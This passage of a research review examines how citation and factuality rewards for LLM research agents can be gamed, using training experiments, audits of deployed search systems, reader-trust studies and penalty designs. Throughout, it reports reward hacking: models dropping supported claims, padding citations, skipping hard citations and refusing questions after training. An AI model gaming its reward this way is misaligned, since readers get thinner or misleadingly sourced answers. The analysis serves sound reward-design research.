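Factuality rewards raise a similar problem. Factual precision is the share of an answer's claims that evidence supports, so its denominator, like that of citation recall, depends on what the model chose to write. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* states that rewarding factual precision alone makes answers much shorter, because one correct fact scores as well as fifty. To prevent this, it proposes a reward with three parts:

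reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number. The second part rewards detail and the third rewards relevance. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which uses this reward as a baseline, also says the extra parts are meant to prevent overly short answers.

The paper's own tests don't show the expected shortening. The table gives averages over six benchmarks.

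| Detail weight λ | Relevance weight μ | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Comparisons won (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Before training | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

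Without the detail and relevance parts of the reward, the total number of claims fell from 45.6 to 40.1, but only because the model made fewer unsupported claims. The paper's main model was also trained with the detail weight at zero, and it still made 23% more supported claims than the original. Adding a small detail reward without a relevance reward made the answers less useful, because the model filled them with true but general statements.

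The 1 in the denominator may explain part of this. If every claim is correct, an answer with one claim scores 1/2, an answer with ten scores 10/11, and an answer with fifty scores 50/51. The formula therefore strongly discourages one-fact answers even when λ is zero.

Answers did get shorter before reinforcement learning, when the researchers fine-tuned the model on the most factually precise of ten sampled answers to each question. Precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, and the number of supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5. Selecting for precision probably contributed to the drop, but the cause isn't certain because the same examples also taught the model to write out its reasoning first.

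*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* independently tested the reward above by retraining a model at λ = 0, without the relevance part and for a tenth of the original number of steps. Supported claims fell modestly, from 12.1 to 10.9 per answer on biographies and from 20.0 to 18.1 on general questions, while precision rose by one to three points. The reward stayed flat, so this run is weak evidence of what full training would do. A rerun that included the relevance part behaved the same way.

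The same researchers tested FLAME, which trains on pairs of answers ranked by factual precision without the added 1. On biographies, supported claims fell from 12.0 to 10.6 and precision didn't improve. But FLAME fine-tunes on examples before it trains on the ranked pairs, and this second stage changed little across the methods tested.

A stricter reward had a much larger effect. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, an answer earns 1 if the evidence supports every claim and 0 otherwise. An answer with no more than the minimum detail loses up to 0.2. The table shows results from training that scored only the final answer. Multiplying the number of claims by the share supported gives the approximate number of supported claims.

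| Model and test set | Claims per answer | Share supported (%) | Supported claims, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B, FACTS Grounding | 14.2 to 6.2 | 85.2 to 95.4 | 12.1 to 5.9 |
| MiMo-7B, FactScore | 19.7 to 9.6 | 19.1 to 32.7 | 3.8 to 3.1 |
| MiMo-7B, LongFact | 23.3 to 15.9 | 84.7 to 90.5 | 19.7 to 14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, FACTS Grounding | 8.5 to 4.5 | 83.6 to 92.6 | 7.1 to 4.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, FactScore | 16.6 to 5.2 | 28.7 to 52.2 | 4.8 to 2.7 |
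| Qwen3-4B, LongFact | 22.6 to 11.2 | 89.9 to 96.2 | 20.3 to 10.8 |

The number of supported claims fell in every row, so the models were removing supported claims along with unsupported ones. In a second version, which also checked a summary of the model's reasoning, that number fell in five of the six cases. Of these tests, FACTS Grounding is the closest to a cited report, because the model answers from a document it is given. MiMo-7B lost about half of its supported claims on that test.

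The penalty for thin answers was too small to stop models from dropping claims. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of passing, an answer with 14 claims passes 49% of the time and one with six claims passes 74% of the time. Cutting eight claims therefore raises the expected reward by about 0.25, which is more than the maximum penalty of 0.2. After training, the Qwen3-4B models also refused about 30% of FactScore questions, according to a human check.

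### How this compares with the evidence for padding

Claim dropping has appeared in more kinds of training than padding has, and some of the losses are large. But the clearest cases come from training that rewarded the share of supported sentences or fully supported answers. None of these experiments varied a penalty on useless citations and counted the claims that remained, so they provide little evidence about citation precision by itself. They do support the concern about any reward that rises when a model writes less, including citation recall.

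The evidence for padding is narrower than the evidence for claim dropping, but more direct, because the SelfCite selection experiments changed the citations while keeping the statements fixed. No experiment has tested claim dropping under a citation reward with that much control. The closest evidence is from Huang and colleagues, whose model wrote fewer supported sentences on ExpertQA after reinforcement learning, even with a coverage term in the reward. In a separate test on ASQA, removing that term didn't shorten the answers.

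Citation precision can also rise without the agent dropping required content. DR Tulu's citation precision and rubric coverage both rose during reinforcement learning, although most of its reward came from the rubrics. The evidence on whether agents cite less is even weaker. *MCite-RL* fixes the number of citations at one, Pham and colleagues used no citations, and Goyal found no decline in references but tested only 40 questions. An agent that kept its claims but stopped citing the difficult ones would easily satisfy a precision reward, and these experiments wouldn't have detected it.

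## Citation counts and accuracy in deployed research systems

Audits of deployed research systems measure how many citations readers see and how often the cited pages support the text. They can't establish which reward, if any, produced a pattern of citing, because an auditor sees the answer and its links but not the reward used in training, the system's instructions or the search results the system discarded.

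### Four search engines in 2023

Liu and colleagues audited four search engines that wrote their own answers. In February and March 2023, they sent each engine 1,450 questions, including past Google searches, new Reddit questions and essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. Thirty-four annotators first rated how useful each answer seemed, then checked its sentences and citations against the linked pages. Three people annotated each of 250 answers, and pairs of annotators agreed more than 82% of the time.

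The last column of the table gives BLEU, a measure of how closely the wording of an answer matches its source.

| Engine | Citation recall (%) | Citation precision (%) | Usefulness (out of 5) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7 | 89.5 | 4.34 | 44.1 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6 | 72.0 | 4.48 | 30.0 |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7 | 72.7 | 4.56 | 22.3 |
| YouChat | 11.1 | 63.6 | 4.62 | 28.6 |

On average, citation recall was 51.5% and citation precision was 74.5%, so missing support was a bigger problem than useless citations. YouChat often gave no source for its statements, yet annotators rated its answers the most useful.

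Engines with higher citation precision tended to be perceived as less useful (a correlation of −0.96). Liu and colleagues suggest that copying explains this, because copied text nearly always matches its source but may not answer the question. Engines whose wording was closer to their sources tended to have higher precision (a correlation of 0.80). When asked whether cooperation or competition guides the evolution of society, for example, Bing Chat closely paraphrased pages about biological evolution.

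Both correlations are based on only four engines, and the usefulness ratings differ by less than 0.3 points. The engines also used different models, search systems and page designs. Bing Chat's results fit what a precision reward might produce, but we can't tell from the audit whether Microsoft used one.

### Counting supported citations

Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, evaluated newer systems on 100 research tasks, half in English and half in Chinese. A language model extracts each statement from a report together with the web address it cites. If several statements attribute the same fact to the same page, it keeps only one. It then decides whether each page supports its statement, which gives two measures:

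- Citation accuracy is the share of these statement-page pairs that pass, calculated for each report and then averaged.
- Effective citations are the average number of pairs per report that pass.

The number of effective citations has no upper limit, and citations that fail don't reduce it. As a reward, it would have a break-even probability of zero, like citation recall. Removing repeats stops a system from gaining by citing one page repeatedly for the same fact. But a second page that supports the same fact still adds one to the count, as does any easily sourced extra fact, so longer reports have an advantage.

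The table gives the June 2025 results. The last column estimates the number of unsupported citations per report from the other two.

| System | Effective citations | Citation accuracy (%) | Unsupported citations, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 111.21 | 81.44 | 25 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 40.79 | 77.96 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 32.88 | 81.81 | 7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 32.48 | 93.68 | 2 |
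| Perplexity Deep Research | 31.26 | 90.24 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 31.08 | 81.92 | 7 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 14.74 | 78.66 | 4 |
| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning | 11.34 | 48.67 | 12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 9.78 | 94.04 | 1 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 8.67 | 74.42 | 3 |
| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro | 8.35 | 39.36 | 13 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 8.15 | 83.59 | 2 |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 4.95 | 84.98 | 1 |
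| GPT-4o with search | 4.79 | 88.41 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 4.42 | 87.83 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with search | 4.35 | 84.58 | 1 |

Across all 16 systems, there was almost no correlation between accuracy and the estimated total number of citations. Among the four dedicated research agents, the two with the most citations were the least accurate, but four systems are too few to establish a trend. The two Gemini 2.5 Pro systems are more closely comparable. The research agent had more than three times as many effective citations as the version with ordinary search, but almost the same accuracy.

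At the same accuracy, a report with more citations has more unsupported ones. A Gemini research report had about 25 unsupported citations, compared with about three in a Perplexity report. The effective citation count does not show this difference because it excludes unsupported citations.

Du and colleagues presented *DeepResearch Bench* at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. In later figures from a third-party summary of the paper, Gemini's research agent rose to 165.34 effective citations while its accuracy fell to 78.30%. Accuracy also fell for two agents whose citation counts barely changed, from 90.24% to 82.63% for Perplexity's and from 77.96% to 75.01% for OpenAI's, so the higher count may not explain Gemini's decline. Changes to the products or to the web pages could explain all three declines.

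In the same summary, a LangChain agent that runs on GPT-5 has the highest score for overall report quality (50.60) but a citation accuracy of only 32.94%. Its 21.06 effective citations imply about 43 unsupported ones, nearly as many as in Gemini's much longer list. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) adopts the effective citation count together with citation accuracy.

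*ReportBench* (2025) gives systems the topics of academic surveys and checks their references against a known list of relevant ones. OpenAI Deep Research averaged 9.89 references per report, with 38.5% on the list, while Gemini Deep Research averaged 32.42, with 14.5% on the list. Gemini thus cited about 22 more references per report, but only about one more from the list.

A reference can support a statement without being on that list, so the others may still have been useful. Gemini cited many more sources than OpenAI, but its reports averaged only slightly more cited statements (96.2, compared with 88.2). The sources supported 72.94% of Gemini's cited statements and 78.87% of OpenAI's. Gemini's larger number of sources could reflect its search system as easily as a reward for variety.

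### How many of the listed sources are needed

None of these measures shows whether a system could have made the same statements with fewer sources. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measures this with source necessity, the share of listed sources needed to support all the relevant statements that have any support. A language model compares every statement in an answer with every listed source, whether or not the statement cites it. The answers came from public search engines and research agents, which were asked 303 questions, and the results are as of August 2025.

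Suppose an answer lists five sources. The first supports three statements, the second supports a fourth, and the other three support only statements that the first two already cover. The first two sources are enough, so source necessity is 2/5.

This is the closest any of these audits comes to measuring padding directly, but it evaluates the source list rather than individual citations. A source that is essential to one statement still counts as necessary even if the answer also cites it uselessly for ten others. A source that the answer lists but never cites lowers the score, even though it adds no citations to the text.

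| System | Listed sources | Statements | Citations per statement | Sources never cited (%) | Source necessity (%) | Citation accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 18.3 | 141.6 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 87.5 | 79.1 |
| YouChat Deep Research | 57.2 | 52.7 | 0.8 | 66.3 | 63.2 | 72.3 |
| GPT-5 with search | 13.5 | 34.9 | 0.4 | 51.7 | 32.8 | 31.4 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 33.2 | 23.9 | 0.2 | 14.5 | 33.1 | 50.3 |
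| Copilot Think Deeper | 3.6 | 36.7 | 0.3 | 32.6 | 31.2 | 62.1 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 7.7 | 30.1 | 0.2 | 57.5 | 5.5 | 58.0 |

GPT-5 Deep Research had the most citations per statement and also the highest source necessity and accuracy, so its frequent citing didn't come with a long list of unnecessary sources. It cited 18 sources about 200 times, or about 11 times each on average, and some of those citations could still be redundant.

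Narayanan Venkit and colleagues describe YouChat as over-citing, which they say leads to "search fatigue", but they mostly observed a long source list rather than extra citations on sentences. YouChat averaged less than one citation per statement and never cited two thirds of its listed sources. A developer could shorten such a list by changing the page design, without retraining the model.

The necessity scores should be read with caution. The smallest set of sources that supports every supported statement is a minimum set cover. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues instead describe calculating a minimum vertex cover on a graph that links each statement to the sources supporting it. A vertex cover must include at least one end of every link.

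Suppose two sources each support the same two statements. One source is enough, but the graph connecting sources to statements has four links, and covering them takes two vertices. If the size of the vertex cover is the number of necessary sources, both sources count as necessary. This method can overestimate the number of necessary sources but never underestimate it, so the scores could understate redundancy.

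Some of the published averages are also hard to reconcile. YouChat's answers averaged 52.7 statements, of which 45.5% were relevant, and 74.6% of those had no support. That leaves about six supported statements, which can't require more than six sources. But a source necessity of 63.2% would mean that about 36 sources were necessary.

Gemini's figures are similarly inconsistent. At 0.2 citations per statement, its answers contained about five citations each, but if only 14.5% of its 33.2 sources went uncited, each answer cited about 28 sources. Multiplying averages gives only approximate counts, and a few answers with very long source lists could distort the averages, but gaps this large make the scores for these two systems unreliable. The paper also gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3% in its table and 40.3% in its text.

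The support judge adds more uncertainty, since its decisions had a correlation of 0.62 with human labels on 100 checks. About 15% of the links didn't open, so the calculations exclude those sources.

*DeepTRACE* also measures citation thoroughness, which favors more citing. It is the number of correct citations an answer makes divided by the number it could have made with its listed sources. If three listed sources support a statement and the answer cites one, thoroughness for that statement is 1/3. Citing the other two raises it to 1, but source necessity stays the same. Training on thoroughness would therefore reward adding citations to statements that already have a correct one.

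Audits can report very different citation accuracy for products with the same name. Perplexity's research agent scored 90.24% in *DeepResearch Bench* and 58.0% in *DeepTRACE*, while OpenAI's agent had similar scores in both, at 77.96% and 79.1% respectively. The audits used different questions, dates and methods of extracting citations, so neither set of scores measures a fixed property of a system.

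### Citations per sentence and per claim

Citation counts are easier to interpret relative to the length of the text. *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025) reports citation counts and text lengths for several research systems and for human-written texts. The table shows the number of citations per sentence.

| Writer | Sentences | Different references | Citations in the text | Citations per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
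| Human authors | 28 | 23 | 27 | 1.0 |
| Search agent, GPT-4.1 | 16 | 10 | 61 | 3.8 |
| Search agent, o3 | 24 | 11 | 16 | 0.7 |
| Search agent, Claude | 27 | 13 | 8 | 0.3 |
| Search agent, Llama 4 | 16 | 9 | 5 | 0.3 |
| OpenScholar, Llama 4 | 26 | 9 | 19 | 0.7 |
| STORM, Llama 4 | 31 | 18 | 21 | 0.7 |
| DeepResearcher, Llama 4 | 35 | 8 | 7 | 0.2 |

The GPT-4.1 agent cited nearly four times as often per sentence as the human authors, but used fewer than half as many references. It cited each reference about six times. Padding would produce this pattern, but so could citing the same reference for different claims. Every other system cited less often per sentence than the human authors.

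ScholarQA-CS2, the benchmark behind the SQAv2 results for DR Tulu and *DEEPRUBRIC*, scores citation recall and precision separately. In *AstaBench*, Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2025) built it from real questions about computer science.

Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) explain in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* that the benchmark's citation precision counts a citation as correct if it fully or partially supports its claim, so duplicates of good sources don't lower the score. DR Tulu's high precision on this benchmark therefore doesn't rule out redundant citations.

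The benchmark also averages precision within each claim before averaging across claims, which limits the penalty for adding many irrelevant citations to one claim. Suppose a report has ten claims with one good citation each, and the agent adds nine irrelevant citations to one of them. Precision for that claim falls to 0.1, but the report's precision falls only to 0.91. If every citation counted equally, the report's precision would fall to 10/19, or 0.53.

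A separate measure, answer relevance, penalizes paragraphs that don't address the question. Hwang and colleagues added it because they saw research systems drift off topic more often than invent facts. The measure discourages padding a report with easy but irrelevant claims, but it doesn't discourage adding unnecessary citations to a relevant claim.

Part of any difference in scores between products could also come from the form of the evidence given to the judge. The benchmark checks excerpts from the cited sources and gives half credit when only a title is available. OpenAI Deep Research and GPT-5 provide web addresses instead of excerpts, so Shao and colleagues downloaded the pages and used their text. Their own agent cites short snippets. A full page contains more text that might support a claim, but it may also contain menus and advertisements or fail to load.

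### Other reasons for high counts

The strongest evidence against attributing high citation counts to training is that the same model's count varies widely between benchmarks. GPT-4.1 averaged about five citations per report in *DeepResearch Bench* and 61 in *DeepScholar-Bench*, with no known change in training. The two benchmarks count citations somewhat differently, but the tasks, the instructions and the software around the model must account for most of the twelvefold difference.

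The simplest explanation for heavy citation is that a system is instructed to do it. DR Tulu, for example, is instructed to support every nontrivial claim, and a model that follows such an instruction will cite heavily whatever reward its developer used. Auditors' settings can also affect the count. Du and colleagues set models with built-in search to retrieve as much context as possible, which gave the models more material to cite than they might have had by default.

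Search systems limit what a model can cite. In the 2023 audit, the same engines had an average citation recall of 63.4% on Google questions with a short known answer and 44.3% on the Oxford essay questions. Liu and colleagues suggest that relevant pages were harder to find for the essay questions. *AstaBench* provides a shared collection of papers and search tools, so differences between agents using them are less likely to come from access to better sources.

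In systems with several agents, citations can also go missing when one agent passes its work to another. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces errors to the researcher agents, which write notes from sources, or the orchestrator, which combines the notes into a report. In one case, a researcher cited a 1992 letter to Berkshire shareholders, and the orchestrator kept the point but dropped the citation. In another, a researcher took a percentage from two documents but cited a third that didn't contain it. The first error lowers the citation count, and the second leaves a claim with the wrong source. Both can occur without a reward that encourages them.

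Some products list every page they retrieved, while others list only the pages they cite. NeevaAI placed its answers within ordinary search results and gave no answer to 22.7% of questions, whereas the other three engines answered almost all of them. These choices can change both the number of sources and the difficulty of the questions that count toward a score.

The Allen Institute for AI publishes data on how often its research assistant, Asta, cites each paper. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) notes that these data show citation patterns for the tool as a whole but not for individual questions. They therefore can't show whether a typical report cites five sources for a claim that needs one.

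Several citations on one sentence may all be useful. Each may support a different part of it, as in the cycling example of Liu and colleagues, or independent sources may confirm a disputed figure. Under source necessity, an independent confirmation is redundant, even when a careful author would include it. Two news reports repeating the same press release would score the same as two separate experiments, because the score depends only on whether a source supports the statement, not on where the source got its information.

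## How readers respond to the number of citations

Training on human preferences could also cause over-citing, even without an explicit reward for citations. Developers use people's choices between pairs of answers to build a reward model, which predicts the answer people will prefer, and then use its predictions as the reward. If people tend to choose answers with more citations, the reward model may score such answers higher, and an agent could then learn to add citations.

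### Votes in Search Arena

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected votes on a public website where anyone could put a question to two anonymous models with web search. The answers appeared side by side in random order, and the user could at any point vote for either one, call a tie, or mark both as bad. Between March 18 and May 8, 2025, the site gathered 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes.

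To analyze the votes, the team used a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength and predicts the winner from the difference. They then added a term for citations:

log odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + β × (normalized difference in citations)

The estimated β for citation count was 0.209 and statistically significant. If models A and B are equally strong and A's answer is one unit ahead on the normalized scale (one unit is not one citation), A should win about 55% of the decided votes instead of 50%. For answer length, β was 0.334, which gives about 58% by the same calculation. The effect of citations was largest for questions that asked for analysis and was not significant for those that asked for practical guidance.

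Miroyan and colleagues then tested whether the content of the citations affected votes. For about 800 conversations, a language model compared each claim with the page it cited and labeled the page as supporting, irrelevant or contradicting. The coefficient was 0.285 for the number of supporting citations and 0.273 for the number of irrelevant ones, while the number of contradicting citations had no significant effect. Voters seem to have given irrelevant citations almost as much credit as supporting ones.

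This result is less stark than it seems because the judge had no label for partial support. Some of the "irrelevant" pages were on a related subject, or the claim differed slightly from what the page said, so some of these citations may have helped readers. Answers that make more claims also tend to have more citations of both kinds, and voters may have liked the additional claims.

The main coefficient for citations may also partly reflect answer length, since longer answers won more often and Miroyan and colleagues don't report controlling for length. Better search could also produce both more citations and better answers. One Perplexity model, sonar-pro, won 63.9% of its comparisons when it retrieved more web content and 57.6% at the default setting. With more content, it cited more sources and wrote longer answers.

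Models with a reasoning step don't fit the pattern in which more citations go with more wins. Perplexity's sonar-reasoning cited fewer sources than sonar but won 60.1% of its comparisons, while sonar won 55.8%. Miroyan and colleagues describe their analysis as purely correlational.

### A randomized test of trust

An experiment can avoid these problems by changing only the citations. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 303 paid participants to see answers with zero, one or five citations. Each participant asked ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences.

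The links came from Google rather than ChatGPT. The researchers searched for pages relevant to each answer and attached the top one or five results. For a random subset of participants, they replaced these with links from other people's questions.

Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Both groups with citations differed significantly from the group without, but not from each other. The first citation raised trust by 0.37 points, and the next four added 0.07. This comparison comes close to isolating the effect of padding an answer with citations, because the answer stayed short and only the number of citations increased.

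The evidence that random citations increase trust is weaker. In a regression that controlled for demographics, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points over no citations. Random citations scored 0.27 points below relevant ones, and so about 0.13 points above no citations. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust, but this difference is small relative to the standard errors of about 0.09 on each of the two estimates. Their analysis also treats the ten ratings from each participant as independent, which probably understates the uncertainty in all these results.

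Participants could check a citation by moving the mouse over its number, which showed the web address. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). Of the 101 participants who saw five citations, 59 checked at least once, compared with 24 of the 96 who saw one. People may check more when there are more citations, but they are also more likely to move the mouse over one by accident.

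Participants reported lower trust in the answers they checked. Ding and colleagues interpret this as a sign that checking may not have lowered trust, since people who already doubt an answer have more reason to check it. When participants checked random citations, their average trust was 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations. Checking a random citation also didn't significantly lower their trust in later answers.

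The experiment measured only trust, which is not the same as usefulness. In the 2023 audit by Liu and colleagues, the search engine that cited least was rated the most useful.

### Expert readers and model judges

Researchers who vote on scientific answers seem to dislike high citation counts. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analyzed 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, judged by 102 researchers, and 169 from ResearchQA, judged by 31 annotators with PhD-level training. The voters had access to the cited sources. In SciArena, both models in a comparison also used the same retrieved documents, so differences in search quality can't explain the votes.

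The analysis separates the number of citations from their variety, which it measures with entropy. Eight citations to eight different sources have an entropy of 3 bits, while eight split evenly between two sources have 1 bit. The analysis also controls for answer length and for how much of an answer's content does not appear in the other answer.

An increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations was associated with a chance of winning that was 3.5 points lower in SciArena and 6.5 points lower in ResearchQA. The same increase in variety was associated with a higher chance of winning, by 1.8 and 11.7 points respectively. By these estimates, citing the same source again makes an answer less attractive to experts, while citing a new source has two opposing effects because it increases both the number and the variety of citations.

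This may partly explain why the experts and the Search Arena voters responded differently. Miroyan and colleagues describe their measure as the number of cited sources and don't separate it from variety, so their voters may have been responding to a wider range of sources. The two groups also differed in expertise and asked different questions. Both analyses are correlational.

Hou and colleagues also had four language models judge the same pairs of answers without access to the sources. One of them, Skywork-Critic-70B, is a trained reward model. The table shows how an answer's chance of winning in SciArena changed with a one-standard-deviation increase in each measure.

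| Judge | More citations (points) | More variety (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | −3.5 | +1.8 |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | −12.8 | +7.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.1 | +7.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | not significant | +5.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | not significant | +6.2 |

The one reward model in the test therefore penalized citation count more heavily than people did. An agent trained with it would gain little by repeating a citation, but it could still gain by citing more sources than it needs, because every judge favored variety. The penalty also depended on the data, since none of the four models strongly penalized high counts on ResearchQA.

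Judges without the sources have to rely on how a reference list looks. When Hou and colleagues shuffled the words in an answer's reference titles or changed the years, the model judges' preference for that answer fell by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Swapping the links so that they no longer matched the titles lowered it by only 2 to 4 points. *Justice or Prejudice?*, an earlier study of model judges, tests for a related bias by adding a fake citation to the weaker of two answers, which shouldn't change the verdict.

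Models may also mark more sentences as needing citations than people do. In *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026), all but one of the models tested were more likely than people to choose sentences that Wikipedia editors had marked "Citation needed". Two models exceeded the human rate by more than 25%. A reward that relies on a model to decide which claims need a source, as DR Tulu's does, could encourage citations that readers wouldn't miss.

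### How often readers open citations

Most readers don't check whether citations are good. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people clicked on a cited source in 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, Google's generated summary. Many of those visits were probably quick lookups, and checking sources matters less for those than for a research report.

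People hovered over or clicked on references more often when they had a reason to check them, but the rates were still low. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. Students hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time for every system. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems with less accurate references.

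Experts take citations on trust too. In *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026), peer reviewers say they assume a paper's citations are sound unless something makes them suspicious. They overlook some citations because they lack the time or expertise to check them.

People also use only a fraction of the citations they receive. Participants in *Seeing to Think?* (2026) wrote essays with an AI system that showed them about 26 citations each. Their essays contained about 5.4 citations on average, and that average hardly changed across four ways of displaying the sources. The other citations may still have helped, since a writer can learn from a source without citing it.

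Developers would learn almost nothing about citation quality from how often users click on citations. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) found that users of a scientific research assistant clicked on citation links slightly more often in reports that a language model had rated highly, but the correlation was only 0.026.

No published study appears to have measured how much time readers spend on redundant citations. Ouyang and Narechania recorded hovers, clicks and satisfaction, but not the time spent checking. The amount of checking depends on how many of the citations support the sentence. If a sentence has k citations, g of which support it, and a reader opens them in random order until finding one that does, the reader opens (k + 1)/(g + 1) sources on average.

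When a sentence has one good citation, a reader verifying it opens one source. If the agent adds four irrelevant citations, the reader opens three on average. If it adds four good duplicates instead, the reader still opens only one. When none of the five citations supports the sentence, the reader has to open them all. Irrelevant citations therefore slow down a reader who wants to verify a claim, while duplicates add little beyond clutter. An editor who has to check every citation would spend extra time on both.

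Having a model check the references may not help much. *GhostCite* (2026) asked 13 models with web search to classify 100 references as valid or invalid, half of which were invalid. Their average accuracy was 38%, worse than guessing. The most accurate model reached 56%, but it rejected 88% of the valid references.

### From votes to rewards

For preference votes to cause over-citing, voters must favor citations, a reward model must learn this preference, and training must make the agent cite more. Search Arena provides correlational evidence for the first step, at least among the general public. None of the studies here covers all three steps. Miroyan and colleagues suggest training reward models on their data but didn't do so, and the only trained reward model that Hou and colleagues tested gave lower scores to responses with many citations.

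The scoring model in Naboulsi's study favored answers with more citations, but Naboulsi didn't use it as a reward. Even when the two answers differed by at most one citation, the scoring model preferred the post-trained model's answer in 78.8% of pairs. Most of this preference came from pairs where one answer had one citation and the other had none. This fits the trust experiment, where only the first of five citations affected trust.

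The Search Arena votes are correlational, so they can't show whether readers want more citations. A reward model trained on such votes may still learn to reward citations, even if answers with more of them win because they are longer or come from better searches. The agent could then add citations without improving the answer. Hou and colleagues make the same point about model judges.

Preference models can also exaggerate such patterns. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) studied surface features such as verbosity and found that, on average, they had a correlation of +0.36 with the models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. If citation count behaves the same way, a weak preference among voters could become a strong one in the reward.

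Votes are also a poor measure of the harm bad citations do. Suppose an irrelevant citation makes an answer slightly more appealing to every voter but wastes the time of those who check it. If one voter in ten checks, the harm to that voter must be more than ten times the appeal to each voter before the average vote turns against the citation. At the 1% click rate on Google's summaries, it would have to be more than 100 times. Search Arena users could also vote before opening any links, and those votes would not reflect the wasted time at all.

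A precision term can account for the time readers lose on irrelevant citations by penalizing those citations whether or not a voter notices them. ALCE's rule roughly reflects the time lost by a reader who stops at the first good source, but judging the relevance of the pooled evidence does not. Without measurements of this lost time, developers have to use their own judgment to set the size of the penalty.

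## Reward designs meant to balance the two

Developers can discourage padding by weighting precision more heavily, penalizing each citation, changing which citations count, or rewarding required content separately. The ten-sentence answer from the earlier derivations shows which problems remain under each design. Seven of its sentences have one correct citation each, and three have no citations. The agent can add a duplicate of a good source, add an irrelevant citation to a supported sentence, find a good source for an uncited sentence, or delete an uncited sentence. Unless noted otherwise, precision follows ALCE's rule and the judge makes no mistakes.

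### Weighting precision with F-beta

F-beta with a beta below 1 is meant to discourage guessing. It raises the break-even probability and makes an irrelevant citation lower the score more. In the example, adding one irrelevant citation lowers the score by 0.088 at a beta of 0.5, by 0.046 at a beta of 1 (F1), and by 0.016 at a beta of 2.

Changing beta has no effect on duplicate citations, because ALCE's rule counts them as correct. It also doesn't remove the incentive to drop claims. At a beta of 0.5, deleting an uncited sentence raises the score by 0.025, and finding a good source for it raises the score by 0.031. Deletion needs no search and can't fail, so the agent may well prefer it.

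The theory of F-beta comes from work on classifiers, and no published training run appears to have tested different values of beta for citations. Shao and colleagues and *DEEPRUBRIC* both weight recall and precision equally in their rewards.

### A charge for each citation

A fixed charge is simpler. The developer subtracts an amount c for every citation, so a citation is worth adding only if its expected gain exceeds c. Suppose the reward is citation recall minus the charges, the answer has n sentences, and a sentence already has a probability s of passing. A new source that would independently support it with probability q is worth citing if:

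(1 − s) × q / n > c

With ten sentences and a penalty of 0.04 per citation, the agent should cite a source for an uncited sentence if the source has more than a 40% chance of making it pass. If the sentence already has an 80% chance of passing, a second source with a 50% chance adds only 0.01 to expected recall, which is less than the penalty. If the first source has only a 30% chance and the second has a 70% chance, the second adds 0.049, which is more than the penalty. The agent can gain from citing a backup when it doubts the first source, but once a sentence is certain to pass, a duplicate citation only lowers the reward.

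The same penalty would be far too large for a long report. In a report of 40 sentences, supporting one more sentence raises recall by only 0.025, so adding even a fully supporting citation would lower the reward. Dividing the penalty by the number of sentences fixes this. The reward becomes recall minus t times the number of citations per sentence, where t is the probability of support at which adding a citation to an uncited sentence breaks even.

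Scaling the penalty also reduces the gain from deleting an uncited sentence. With the fixed penalty of 0.04, deleting the sentence raises the reward by 0.078, while citing a perfect source for it adds only 0.06. With the scaled penalty and t at 0.4, deletion adds 0.047 and citing a perfect source still adds 0.06. Basing the reward on the number of supported sentences instead of their share would remove the gain from deletion, but it would also reward longer reports.

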